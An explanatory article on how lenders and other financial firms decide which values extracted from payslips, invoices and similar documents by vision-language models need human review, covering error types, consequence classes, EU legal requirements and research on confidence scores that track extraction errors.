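# Human review of uncertain data extracted from documents in regulated finance

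## How extracted data reaches a financial decision

Banks, lenders, insurers and payment firms get much of the information they act on from documents such as payslips, bank statements and invoices. Extraction is the automated reading of the values a firm needs, called fields, from a document into structured data. A field might be a monthly income or a payee's account number. Extraction makes mistakes. A wrong income can lead to a loan that the borrower cannot repay, and a wrong account number can send money to a stranger. Firms therefore have people check some extracted values before acting on them. Checking every value would use up most of what the automation saves, so a firm has to choose which values people check and make sure that those checks are effective.

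### From cheque readers to vision-language models

Document readers were rejecting uncertain data before present-day AI. In 1989, a neural network that read handwritten digits on US mail reduced its error rate to 1% by rejecting about 9% of the digits. Commercial cheque readers did the same in the 1990s. Banks considered a reader economically viable once it could read half of all cheques with under 1% error and pass the rest to human operators, who keyed in the amounts. One such system compared its best reading of the amount with the alternatives and rejected the cheque if its confidence fell below a threshold. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had rejected 31% at the same 1% error rate. Several US banks used the newer system from June 1996, and within two years it was reading millions of cheques a day.

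That 1% is a share of all the cheques. The machine accepted 83% of them, and about 1.2% of the accepted ones were wrong. The 83% is called coverage, the share of fields that a firm uses without human review. The 1.2% is called the auto-accepted error rate, the share of those fields that are wrong.

Engineers built the cheque reader to find one field. Later systems read more, but still needed further training on labelled examples for each task. These included the LayoutLM models, which combined recognised text with its position on the page, and Donut, from 2022, which needed no separate text-recognition step. Vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction together and produce text, removed that training requirement. A firm can now list the fields it wants in plain words and get values back for a document type that nobody trained the model on. But *Perception, Layout,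 and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the Singapore bank OCBC, points out that the values often come without a location on the page or a reliable confidence figure. Unlike the cheque reader, which assembled its answer from pieces of ink, a model that generates text can also produce an amount that appears nowhere on the page.

It is hard to tell how many firms extract data this way, because most surveys count AI of every kind. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, covers 352 financial firms, of which 81% were adopting AI at some level and 70% rated unreliable outputs among the top risks. Small firms and AI enthusiasts are probably over-represented in its sample. In Britain, 86% of the 196 firms that answered the regulators' October 2026 survey used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though Legal 500's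 *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the respondents and the questions had changed. Generative AI, which includes vision-language models, made up 56% of the systems those firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Two other sources are more specific to documents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, puts "Summarization and Information Extraction" first among its members' uses of generative AI in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, but gives no percentage. Finastra, which sells software to banks, surveyed more than 1,500 executives and found that 69% of finance firms were running or piloting AI for "document intelligence management", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*. Finastra has a commercial interest in a high figure, and a pilot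 may involve very few real documents.

### A payslip and an invoice

Suppose a lender offers mortgages and also finances small firms by paying their suppliers' invoices directly. It receives 40,000 documents a month and needs 12 fields from each, or 480,000 fields in total. One document is a mortgage applicant's payslip, with gross pay of £3,450.00, deductions of £812.40 and net pay of £2,637.60. Another is a timber merchant's invoice for £4,000.00 plus £800.00 tax, which gives the IBAN (international bank account number) of the account to pay.

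Image capture turns the applicant's phone photograph of the payslip and the merchant's emailed PDF into page images. If the photograph is blurred or cropped, no later step can recover the lost information from that image. Software can measure sharpness and contrast around each value, and those measurements are useful later as warnings.

Optical character recognition (OCR) then converts images of text into words. For each word, it records a position on the page and often a confidence score. At this point the system has the string "3,450.00" and its coordinates, but nothing identifies it as gross pay.

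The vision-language model attaches meaning to the text, working from the page image and the list of fields. Jin and colleagues instructed the model to return the exact text as printed, give a confidence from 0 to 100, and leave out any field that is absent. They also specified that a net amount excludes tax and a gross amount includes it, because models commonly confuse the two. The software then looks up each returned value among the recognised words to locate it on the page, a step known as grounding.

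Each field now gets a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the value is to be correct. The model's own score is a weak indicator of this, so some systems calculate a separate one from other evidence. Jin and colleagues combine signs of legibility, the value's position on the page, and agreement with a second model. In *Beyond Logprobs*, a study from the software firm Perfios, Kumar (2026) has one model read the document twice under different instructions and treats any disagreement as a warning.

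Hard checks need no judgement. On a payslip, gross pay minus deductions must equal net pay. On an invoice, net plus tax must equal the total. An IBAN contains two check digits. To verify them, the software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers, and divides by 97. The remainder must be 1, and any single misread digit breaks that rule. However, a valid IBAN belonging to someone else passes the check, and three payslip figures all taken from the year-to-date column instead of the monthly one pass the payslip check. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the rules added little because the wrong values were well-formed and the documents had no identifiers with check digits. The team expects the rules to help more on documents that have such identifiers, such as trade orders.

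A field then goes to a person if its confidence score falls below the review threshold the lender has set, or if it fails a hard check. Suppose the applicant's thumb shaded the gross pay in the photograph. That field scores below the threshold and joins the review queue, while the other 11 are auto-accepted fields, which the lender uses without human review. All 12 fields on the invoice meet the threshold and pass their checks, so the invoice gets straight-through processing, meaning no one reviews it.

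A reviewer opens the payslip image beside the extracted value and confirms or corrects it. The lender waits for that approval before using the value, so this is a human-in-the-loop arrangement. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene in time. Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People can also check results at other stages. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, wants people to check AI results at many points along a chain of processes, not just at its end.

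The lender's software then works out what the applicant can afford from an income of £3,450.00, and its payment system sends £4,800.00 to the merchant's account. These last steps can be very fast. Lloyds Banking Group uses an algorithm that cuts income verification for a mortgage from days to seconds, according to Google Cloud (2025), which supplies the platform. British firms remain wary of letting AI agents take such actions. Lewis Silkin reports that under 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. But an extraction error can do harm without an agent, because ordinary payment software sends money to whatever account number the field contains without checking it against the document.

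### How a field goes wrong

Errors in extracted data have different causes, and a confidence score is much better at catching some than others.

| Error | On the payslip | On the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Misread characters | £3,450.00 becomes £8,450.00 | A 3 in the account number becomes an 8 |
| Right value, wrong field | Year-to-date pay appears as monthly pay | The date of printing appears as the issue date |
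| Invented value | An employee number on a payslip that has none | A due date that the merchant never stated |
| Missed field | No value for a pension deduction in small print | No value for a deposit already paid |
| Correct reading of a forgery | The applicant has edited the pay figure | A fraudster has put in another account number |

Signs that a character may have been misread include faint print, easily confused shapes such as 0 and O or 5 and S, and disagreement between the vision-language model and the text recognition. A score based on these signs can drop when they appear, but it will miss a case where both systems make the same mistake. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words do not solve this problem because, as Kumar observes, a model that copies out garbled text can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

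When a value is read correctly but put in the wrong field, checking its position can catch the error, even though checking legibility can't. Jin and colleagues compare where a value sits with where that field appeared on similar past documents. In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite confused the sender with the recipient when asked for the billed customer's name. The model reported a confidence of 0.95, while the combined score was 0.15. In another, it mistook a print timestamp for the issue date, with a reported confidence of 0.94 and a combined score of 0.08. These examples are hand-picked, so they show how the method works but not how often it succeeds. The method is also weakest on layouts that are new to the system.

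Models tend to invent values when the request requires an entry for every field. Kumar found this style of instruction prone to producing plausible inventions. One test is to search for the value in the recognised text and lower its score if it is absent. Absence is strong evidence of an invention but not proof, because text recognition may have failed to read the value. In tests by Jin and colleagues on real invoices, between 13% and 15% of values matched no recognised text. An invented amount may also pass the test by matching an unrelated number on the page.

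A missed field has no value to score. If the field is compulsory, a rule that rejects blanks will catch the omission, and Kumar considers a visible gap less dangerous than a silent error. Omissions in optional fields are harder to catch. Most invoices show no deposit, so a blank looks normal, and if a deposit is missed, the lender pays the full £4,800.00 to a merchant who has already received part of it. Finding such omissions requires a person or a model to reread the whole page for anything the first reading left out.

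The score estimates whether the extracted value matches the page, not whether the page is genuine. If an applicant edits a payslip to show £5,450.00 and the system reads £5,450.00, the extraction is correct and should score highly. A clean forgery may well score higher than a creased original. A clumsy forgery might score lower because a misplaced figure upsets the layout comparison, but so would a genuine payslip from an unfamiliar employer. A reviewer who only compares the value with the image will also approve the forgery. To catch it, the lender needs evidence from outside the document, such as salary credits in the applicant's bank account or a call to the merchant on a number the lender already held.

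### The size of the lender's problem

The lender's system extracts 97% of fields correctly. The other 3% comes to 14,400 wrong fields a month before review. The residual error rate is the share of all fields still wrong after extraction and review. It starts at 3% and falls only to the extent that reviewers correct more fields than they make wrong.

Public tests give much lower accuracy than the 97% figure, which assumes familiar forms and a system tuned to them. Across three document collections and two fairly small models, Jin and colleagues found 52% to 64% of fields correct, even though they say such models have largely solved extraction. Kumar, using OpenAI's older GPT-4o, found about 73% correct. Both studies used the same collection of real invoices, on which Jin and colleagues found 52% and 54% correct, so the gap must come from the choice of model and fields, the instructions and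 the scoring rules. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore of little use until the lender has repeated the measurement on its own documents. At Kumar's failure rate of 26.6%, the same lender would have about 127,700 wrong fields a month.

The number of documents affected by the 14,400 errors depends on how the errors cluster. If errors were independent, a document would have all 12 fields right with probability 0.97^12, or about 69%, and about 12,200 of the 40,000 documents would contain at least one error. In practice, a bad photograph causes errors in several fields at once, so the errors are concentrated in fewer documents, down to a minimum of 1,200 if every field in them is wrong. The lender can estimate the 3% error rate by auditing a sample, but it can't use that estimate to identify which of this month's fields are wrong.

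## Deciding which extracted values need a person

The lender's confidence scores give it some idea of which fields are wrong, but they don't measure how much each mistake would cost. The account number on the timber merchant's invoice scores 0.99. If that score is accurate, there is a 1% chance that £4,800 goes to the wrong account, an average loss of £48 if none of the money comes back. The postcode on a change-of-address form from the same month scores 0.80, and a mistake there means posting a letter again for about £2, an average loss of 40p. A lender that sends only low-scoring fields to its reviewers would have someone check the postcode but would pay the invoice without checking the account number.

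A value with a high score can also be wrong when the print is legible. A date of birth written as 03/04/1990 may enter the database as 4 March instead of 3 April. If an invoice shows one IBAN for the merchant and another for a finance company that collects on its behalf, the system may pick the wrong one.

The lender therefore needs another ranking that does not depend on the score. A consequence class ranks a field by the harm an error in it could do. The lender can set the class in advance, once it knows how it will use the field, whereas the score comes with each document.

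### Five questions about a field

1. What action follows? A payment or a refusal is serious, while a value that only goes into an archive is not. It also matters whether software acts at once or a member of staff looks at the case first.
2. How much harm would an error do, and to whom? The lender will notice its own losses. It may never hear from an applicant whom it wrongly refused, so it has to make a point of counting that harm.
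3. Can anyone reverse it? Correcting a database entry takes a minute. Getting money back from a stranger depends on the stranger, or on the stranger's bank.
4. Would a later step catch the error before it does harm? That step has to use other evidence. An affordability check that reuses the same extracted income will repeat the mistake, and a complaint from an unpaid merchant comes too late to count.
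5. Does the law require a person to take part in the decision?

One way to combine the answers is to sort fields into three classes. A field starts in the high class if an error could cost someone more than £1,000 or wrongly deny them a loan or an account. It starts in the medium class if an error could cost a smaller but noticeable sum or cause days of delay, and in the low class if an error would only be a nuisance. It then moves up a class if nobody can reverse the harm, and down a class if a later step would catch the error in time. If the fifth answer is that the law requires a person to take part, someone has to, whatever the class or score.

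The £1,000 line is arbitrary, and another lender could reasonably draw it elsewhere. The step down is most open to abuse, because each department can easily believe that another will catch its mistakes. The lender should allow it only after feeding known errors into the later step and counting how many get through. There is also pressure to classify fields as more important than they are. If every manager insists that their own field is critical, all 480,000 fields go to reviewers and the classes serve no purpose.

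### Four fields from the lender's documents

| | Payee account number | Monthly income | Date of birth | Postal address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Software pays the invoice | Software approves or refuses the loan | The lender accepts or rejects a customer | The lender posts a letter |
| Harm | A stranger receives £4,800 | An unaffordable loan or a wrongful refusal | A wrongful rejection or a missed match on a sanctions list | A late letter, or a stranger reads it |
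| Reversible? | Only if the recipient or their bank cooperates | Partly: the applicant may already have lost the house | Usually, within days | Yes, apart from the loss of privacy |
| Later step | Check digits, which miss a valid but wrong account | Salary credits on a bank statement | The machine-readable strip on a passport | An address lookup, which misses a real but wrong address |
| Legal requirement? | None in the EU rules below | Yes, from December 2027, if a high-risk AI system assesses the credit | Yes, from July 2027 | None in the EU rules below |
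| Class | High | High | Medium with a passport, otherwise high | Low for routine letters |

For a regular supplier, the account number can move down a class if it matches an account that the merchant has already confirmed, because the match is independent evidence that the number is right. A number that differs from the stored one deserves a phone call, because a misreading, a genuine change of bank and a fraud all look the same at that point.

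Monthly income is harder to classify because figures that are too high and figures that are too low don't get the same checks. If the system reads £3,450 as £8,450, the lender may still notice when it compares the payslip with the applicant's bank statement. If the system reads too low a figure and the software refuses the loan, the application ends before anyone makes that comparison. The comparison therefore can't justify lowering the class unless the lender makes it before refusing anyone.

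The strip of characters at the foot of a passport's photo page repeats the date of birth in a fixed order, with its own check digit. Comparing this date with the printed one catches most misread digits, as well as swapped days and months. A birth certificate has no such strip, so a date taken from one stays in the high class.

The address is in the low class only for routine letters. If the lender also uses it to send payment cards or warnings that a house is about to be repossessed, an error can do serious damage. A field can have a different class for each use, but if the software can't keep the uses separate, the field should get the most serious class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) similarly classify a whole AI system as high-risk if any of its purposes is high-risk, even if others are harmless.

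### Combining the class with the score

The matrix below shows what the lender does with a field based on its class and score. Fields that fail a hard check and compulsory fields with no value go in the right-hand column whatever their score.

| | Score of 0.95 or more | Score from 0.70 to 0.95 | Score below 0.70, failed check or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence | A person confirms the value against the page | A person types the value from the page without seeing the extracted one, and software compares the two | Two people do this separately; if they disagree or can't read the page, the lender asks for a new document |
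| Medium consequence | The lender accepts the value and audits a sample | A person confirms or corrects the value | A person confirms or corrects the value, or asks for a clearer copy |
| Low consequence | The lender accepts the value | The lender accepts the value and audits a sample | A person corrects the value or asks the customer |

The review threshold is 0.70 for the low class and 0.95 for the medium class, while a person reviews every value in the high class, whatever its score. The two figures are placeholders, since the right ones depend on what a review costs and how well the scores track errors.

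Reviewers spend most of their time on the top-left cell. Suppose two of the 12 fields on each document are in the high class, or 80,000 fields a month. At 20 seconds each, confirming them would take about 444 hours, or three people working full time. Checking all 480,000 fields at the same speed would take about 18 people.

Those three salaries let the lender catch serious errors in fields with high scores. Suppose 70,000 of the 80,000 fields score 0.95 or more, and 1% of those are wrong. A system that reviewed only low scores would let through 700 serious errors a month. Reviewers will still miss some of them, especially when 99 of every 100 values they see are correct. That is a good reason to keep the top row small, for instance by moving confirmed supplier accounts down to the medium class.

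The matrix also has a weakness at the bottom, because the classes treat errors one at a time and a single fault can affect thousands of documents. If a large employer redesigns its payslip and the system starts reading the employer's address as the employee's, the lender could send 5,000 letters to the same office. That would be a data breach, even though each letter on its own is only a nuisance. The sample audits are meant to find such patterns, and when similar errors recur, the lender should raise the class until it has fixed the fault.

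### Where the law requires a person

Suppose the lender also takes applications in an EU country, so EU law applies to those applications. (The amounts stay in pounds for simplicity.) The most direct requirement is in the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which sets out how financial firms must check their customers and applies to lenders from 10 July 2027.

Article 76(5) (official text, EUR-Lex) lets firms use automated processes, including AI, to make decisions about customers. But any decision to accept or reject a customer needs "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the outcome. The same applies to decisions on whether to keep a customer, carry out a one-off transaction, or make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. From that date, the lender can't take on customers without a person involved, however good its extraction is.

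Customers can also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity. Article 77 requires the lender to keep copies of the documents, or references that let it produce them immediately, for five years after the relationship ends or the lender turns the customer away. If an applicant disputes a date of birth, the lender should therefore still have the page to check it against.

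Article 76 requires a person to take part in the decision but does not require anyone to check each field. In practice, it is hard to review a decision without checking the values it relies on. If software rejects an applicant because the dates of birth on the passport and the form differ, a reviewer has to look at both dates to ensure that the rejection is accurate. The wording also implies that the reviewer has some authority, because someone who can confirm a value but can't stop the rejection can't ensure that the decision is accurate.

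The article does not define "meaningful". The European Commission has interpreted a similar phrase in a different law, "proper human review" in the AI Act, and its interpretation may be a guide. The Commission expects such a review to be comprehensive and to consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the system's result. By that standard, a review would not be enough if the reviewer saw only the extracted date and an "approve" button.

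The AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or establishing their credit score, which covers mortgage applications. The European Commission considers that this category excludes lending to companies and some non-essential credit, such as holiday loans. A credit scoring system in this category stays there even if the bank also uses it to calculate its capital requirements. For insurers, the equivalent category covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims handling.

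A lender that reviewed only what the law requires would leave some of its largest risks unchecked. These duties do not cover the field where an error costs it most, the account number on an invoice, because reading that number does not help to assess anyone's creditworthiness. They also do not cover a tool that examines the applicant's payslip for signs of forgery, provided that its main purpose is to detect fraud, even if its output later feeds the credit assessment.

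Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, the firm using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must ensure that the people overseeing it have the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For a payslip, competence would include knowing the difference between gross and taxable pay and recognising a year-to-date column. The paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes that organisations also set criteria for the knowledge and even the moral character of the people who intervene. A reviewer's character would be hard to test, but the quality of a human check does depend on the person doing it.

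These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

Some systems may never come under the duties, because the Act covers a system already on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calling this "a loophole" and warning that it encourages companies to launch risky systems early. The lender could benefit from the exemption for a while, but relying on it for long would be unwise, because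 firms often replace vision-language models and a replacement might count as a significant change.

One of the Act's requirements already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Under the revised Article 4, the lender must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with its systems, including those who review extracted fields. These measures must take account of the staff's training and the people the systems affect. The European Parliament and Council removed the earlier duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, so the lender does not have to guarantee a result.

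Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, governs fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In late 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be such a decision, according to *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), the software vendor Meelo's summary of the law for teams that check customers' identities. For the lender, this means that a step before the final refusal can count as a decision in law.

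### Is reading a payslip part of the credit decision?

Suppose a mortgage applicant's photograph of a payslip cuts off everything below the gross pay, so the extraction software can't check that the figures add up. It reads £3,450 as £2,450 and gives the reading a confidence score of 0.97. The lender has no consequence classes yet and accepts the value automatically. The mortgage requires an income of £3,000, so the scoring software refuses the application before anyone has looked at the payslip.

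The scoring software is plainly a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the same is true of the AI that misread the payslip. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system with a listed use if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", or a task that is merely preparatory to the assessment. (Two other exemptions, for improving finished human work and for spotting patterns in past decisions, don't fit.)

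The argument that extraction is exempt starts from Recital 53 of the Act, which explains the exemption. As the European Commission quotes it, the recital gives "an AI system that transforms unstructured data into structured data" as an example of a narrow procedural task, which is almost a definition of extraction. The Commission also accepts that a system may scan visa files, convert them into text and sort them into folders, as long as it does not judge which documents are useful. The payslip reader makes no such judgement, since it only copies a number that the scoring software then uses to assess the loan.

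The Act also bars any system that performs profiling from these exemptions. Profiling means evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation or reliability, and copying an income from a page does not seem to meet that description. There is also a practical argument, since every credit decision depends on its inputs and a clerk's typing error could have caused the same refusal. If an input becomes part of the decision whenever an error in it could change the outcome, the exemption for procedural tasks would cover very little in lending, and firms would face heavy duties for software that only copies text.

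The opposing argument is that the recital's example can't be read in isolation. Article 6(3) exists for systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the European Commission wants its conditions interpreted narrowly. In this case the extracted value settled the outcome. The Commission also says that AI systems that work together to influence an individual decision count as one system, so that firms can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. A part that performs a narrow procedural task keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case". Feeding an income to the scoring software looks very much like that. The scoring software is also likely to perform profiling, which would rule out an exemption for the whole if the two count as one system.

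The Commission's closest examples also support this argument. None of its credit examples involves reading incomes from documents, but its public benefits examples include a chatbot that answers a case handler's factual questions, such as how old an applicant is. The Commission exempts the chatbot partly because it only presents existing facts and partly because the case handler must review them. It also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, subject to the same review requirement, which is missing in the lender's case.

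Confidence scores add a complication, because the European Commission says that a system that scores or ranks input data is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task. The Commission seems to mean scores for how useful a document is. A confidence score is different, since it rates how reliably the software read a number, not the applicant. The lender should still be ready to explain this difference, especially if low scores delay some people's applications more than others'.

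Under the current draft guidelines, extraction is probably part of the decision in this lender's system, because the value went directly into an automated refusal, nobody reviewed it, and the document reader and scoring software have a combined purpose. The argument for exemption is much stronger for a separate document reader whose output goes to an underwriter, if the underwriter compares the income with the payslip before deciding. The same model could therefore be exempt in one firm and high-risk in another, depending on how closely the lender has tied it to the scoring software and whether someone checks the value first.

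The European Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's use is on the high-risk list. It can only help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, and a provider can't obtain an exemption simply by requiring it. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) similarly says that a recruitment tool may still be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

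The guidelines could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500 was still calling it a draft in November. The software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

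The provider of an AI system must classify it, and the provider may not be the vendor. Under the Act, a firm that takes a system that isn't high-risk and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A lender that buys a general document reader and connects it to its credit scoring could be in that position. Vendors also have reason to be careful, because the European Commission would treat a tool marketed for almost any purpose as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the vendor consistently rules them out.

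A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons, including why the system does not perform profiling, before the system goes into use. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment and overrule it, and they can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The lender doesn't have to wait for the courts. If it refuses 600 mortgage applications a month and a reviewer spends two minutes comparing the income in each one with the payslip, the work takes 20 hours. That is little time given the consequences of a wrongful refusal, and the check would have caught the £2,450 error. But if the combined system turns out to be high-risk, the check would not satisfy every duty, because a reviewer who corrects an income has checked only one input to the scoring software. The lender would still need someone with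 the competence and authority to oversee the scoring itself.

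## Getting a confidence score that tracks errors

The lender's thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 are useful only if wrong values tend to score lower than correct ones. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. Scores are calibrated when they match outcomes, so that about 95% of fields scored 0.95 are correct. If the lender gave every field a score of 0.97, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 97% of its fields are correct. But nobody could use them to find errors, because wrong fields would score the same as correct ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a constant score like this to show that calibration is not enough.

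AUROC measures how well a score separates correct values from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing and the constant score both get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. Only the order of the scores affects AUROC, so a score can rank fields well and still be badly calibrated. If the software halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but every field would fall below the lender's thresholds. Good ranking is harder to get than good calibration, because the lender can fix calibration afterwards with a sample of checked fields.

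### Signals from the model itself

The easiest confidence score to get is the one the model states when asked, but models tend to give high numbers whether or not their answers are right. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74 in Jin and colleagues' tests and 0.69 in Kumar's. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives an explanation in its title and found the same pattern in models that reason before they answer. A model that takes the year-to-date figure for monthly pay may be as committed to its answer as one that picks the right column.

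A language model generates text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one, so these probabilities are available without asking the model anything more. Kumar averaged them over each extracted value and got an AUROC of 0.705. An average can hide one doubtful digit among several certain ones. A classifier that Kumar trained on 14 statistics, including the lowest probability and the spread, reached 0.880. But token probabilities can't reveal an error to which the model gives a high probability. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a test on handwritten Old Nepali, low probabilities flagged only 236 of 941 wrong tokens. Some suppliers also withhold the probabilities, so Goh and Mueller (2026) could not test them on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*.

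Another option is to run the model on the same page several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. This works when the errors vary between readings. If a smudge makes the model read £3,450 in 60% of readings and £8,450 in the other 40%, five readings will all agree only about 9% of the time. But if the model wrongly takes the year-to-date figure in 99% of readings, all five will agree on the wrong value about 95% of the time, and the field will get a perfect score. More readings won't help, because they will repeat the same error.

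Jin and colleagues blame systematic errors like this for the low AUROC they got from repeated sampling. Five readings gave 0.54 to 0.73, no better than the same models' stated confidence. Kumar got 0.744, but points out that five readings can produce only six different scores, too few for setting thresholds. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested repeated sampling on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That rate would be far lower on payslips, which are much easier, but systematic errors would still get high confidence scores.

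Repeated sampling may be more useful when combined with the model's stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on mathematics tasks, agreement among samples and stated confidence together ranked answers better than either did alone.

### A second model

A different model may not misread a document in the same way as the first. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) found that five runs of one model agreed with human reviewers 89.2% of the time, while a majority vote of five different models agreed 93.3% of the time.

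However, different models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Two models are unlikely to make the same random misreading of an amount, so their agreement on an amount is probably stronger evidence than agreement on a multiple-choice question. But both could easily choose the year-to-date figure, because it is a plausible wrong answer printed on the page.

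The second model can also check the first one's output instead of reading the page afresh. Goh and Mueller's method makes five such checks, some of the whole document and some field by field, and averages the results. It ranked errors better than simpler checks did on four datasets, but their company, Cleanlab, developed both the method and the datasets.

The method combines field scores into a document score using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. If 11 fields score 0.99 and one scores 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.92, which looks safe, but the harmonic mean is 0.57. Even a low rate of field errors can leave many documents with at least one mistake. On one of the paper's datasets, which has 56 possible fields per document, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right.

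### Evidence on the page

Traditional text recognition works character by character, so it is less likely than a vision-language model to replace an odd word with a familiar one. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on printed pages and had 15 systems transcribe them. On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of general-purpose vision-language models by up to 6.9 percentage points, partly because the models restored the normal spelling. The rate for traditional text recognition rose by less than 0.8 points. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, as its rate rose by at most 0.23 points.

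An applicant's name could therefore change from Jonson to Johnson, and comparing the extracted name with the recognised text might reveal the error. The year-to-date figure would still pass this check, because it is on the page. A correct value can also fail to match, for example when the model converts it to a standard format. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text search failed to locate 688 of 1,263 values in one currency field for this reason.

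Poor image quality gives an earlier warning of possible errors. Software can estimate how sharp the image is around a value by measuring how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Sharpness doesn't help catch errors where the model picks the wrong number from a clear page.

Checking a value's position on the page can catch some of those errors. Jin and colleagues find the nearest label-like word, usually to the left of the value or above it, and measure its distance from the value in multiples of the label's height, so the size of the scan doesn't matter. The software then retrieves the 50 past documents whose text occupies the most similar parts of the page, and uses them to calculate how usual this position is for the field. A misread digit in the right place will still score well. If no past document has a similar layout, the software has to rely on where the field tends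 to appear across all layouts, which is much weaker evidence.

### Working a hard check by hand

The timber merchant's invoice shows £4,000.00 net, £800.00 tax and a total of £4,800.00. If the model reads the tax as £300.00, the software adds £4,000 and £300, gets £4,300, and finds that this is £500 less than the total. At least one of the three values must be wrong, but the sum doesn't identify which. A net amount of £4,500 or a total of £4,300 would also make the figures agree. The software should therefore send all three to a reviewer. The tax rate offers a clue, because £800 is 20% of £4,000, the standard British rate, while £300 is only 7.5%. (An invoice that mixes goods taxed at different rates could produce almost any percentage.)

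Two misreadings that cancel out would pass the check, but this is rare. A bigger danger is that the model calculates a figure instead of reading it. Jin and colleagues told the model that net plus tax equals gross, so it could have worked out an illegible tax amount by subtraction. The amounts would then add up even if the model had misread the gross amount. The lender can reduce this risk by also requiring each amount to match recognised text on the page.

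A correct reading can also fail a hard check. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, Choi, George and colleagues (2026) of the bank BNY tested models on 124 handwritten cheques for which the dataset listed different amounts in words and in figures. A rule that the two must agree would flag all of them, even if a model read both amounts exactly as listed. A person should look at such a cheque, but the failed check is not evidence that the model misread it.

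### Combining the signals: the OCBC study

Because these signals miss different errors, Jin and colleagues combined them. Their system takes 34 measurements of each field and groups them into three channels. The perception channel covers legibility, agreement with the recognised text and the model's stated confidence. The layout channel covers position and the number of similar past documents. The validation channel covers format rules, sums, check digits and agreement with a second model. A gradient-boosted classifier turns the measurements into a probability that the value is correct. It uses a series of 200 small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

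The researchers tested the system on 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms. They ran every test with two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen first and Gemini second.

| | Real invoices | Synthetic invoices | Advertising orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across five readings | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.629 / 0.560 |
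| Stated confidence | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.597 / 0.550 |
| Three channels combined | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.921 / 0.934 |
| Both models' answers merged | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.928 |

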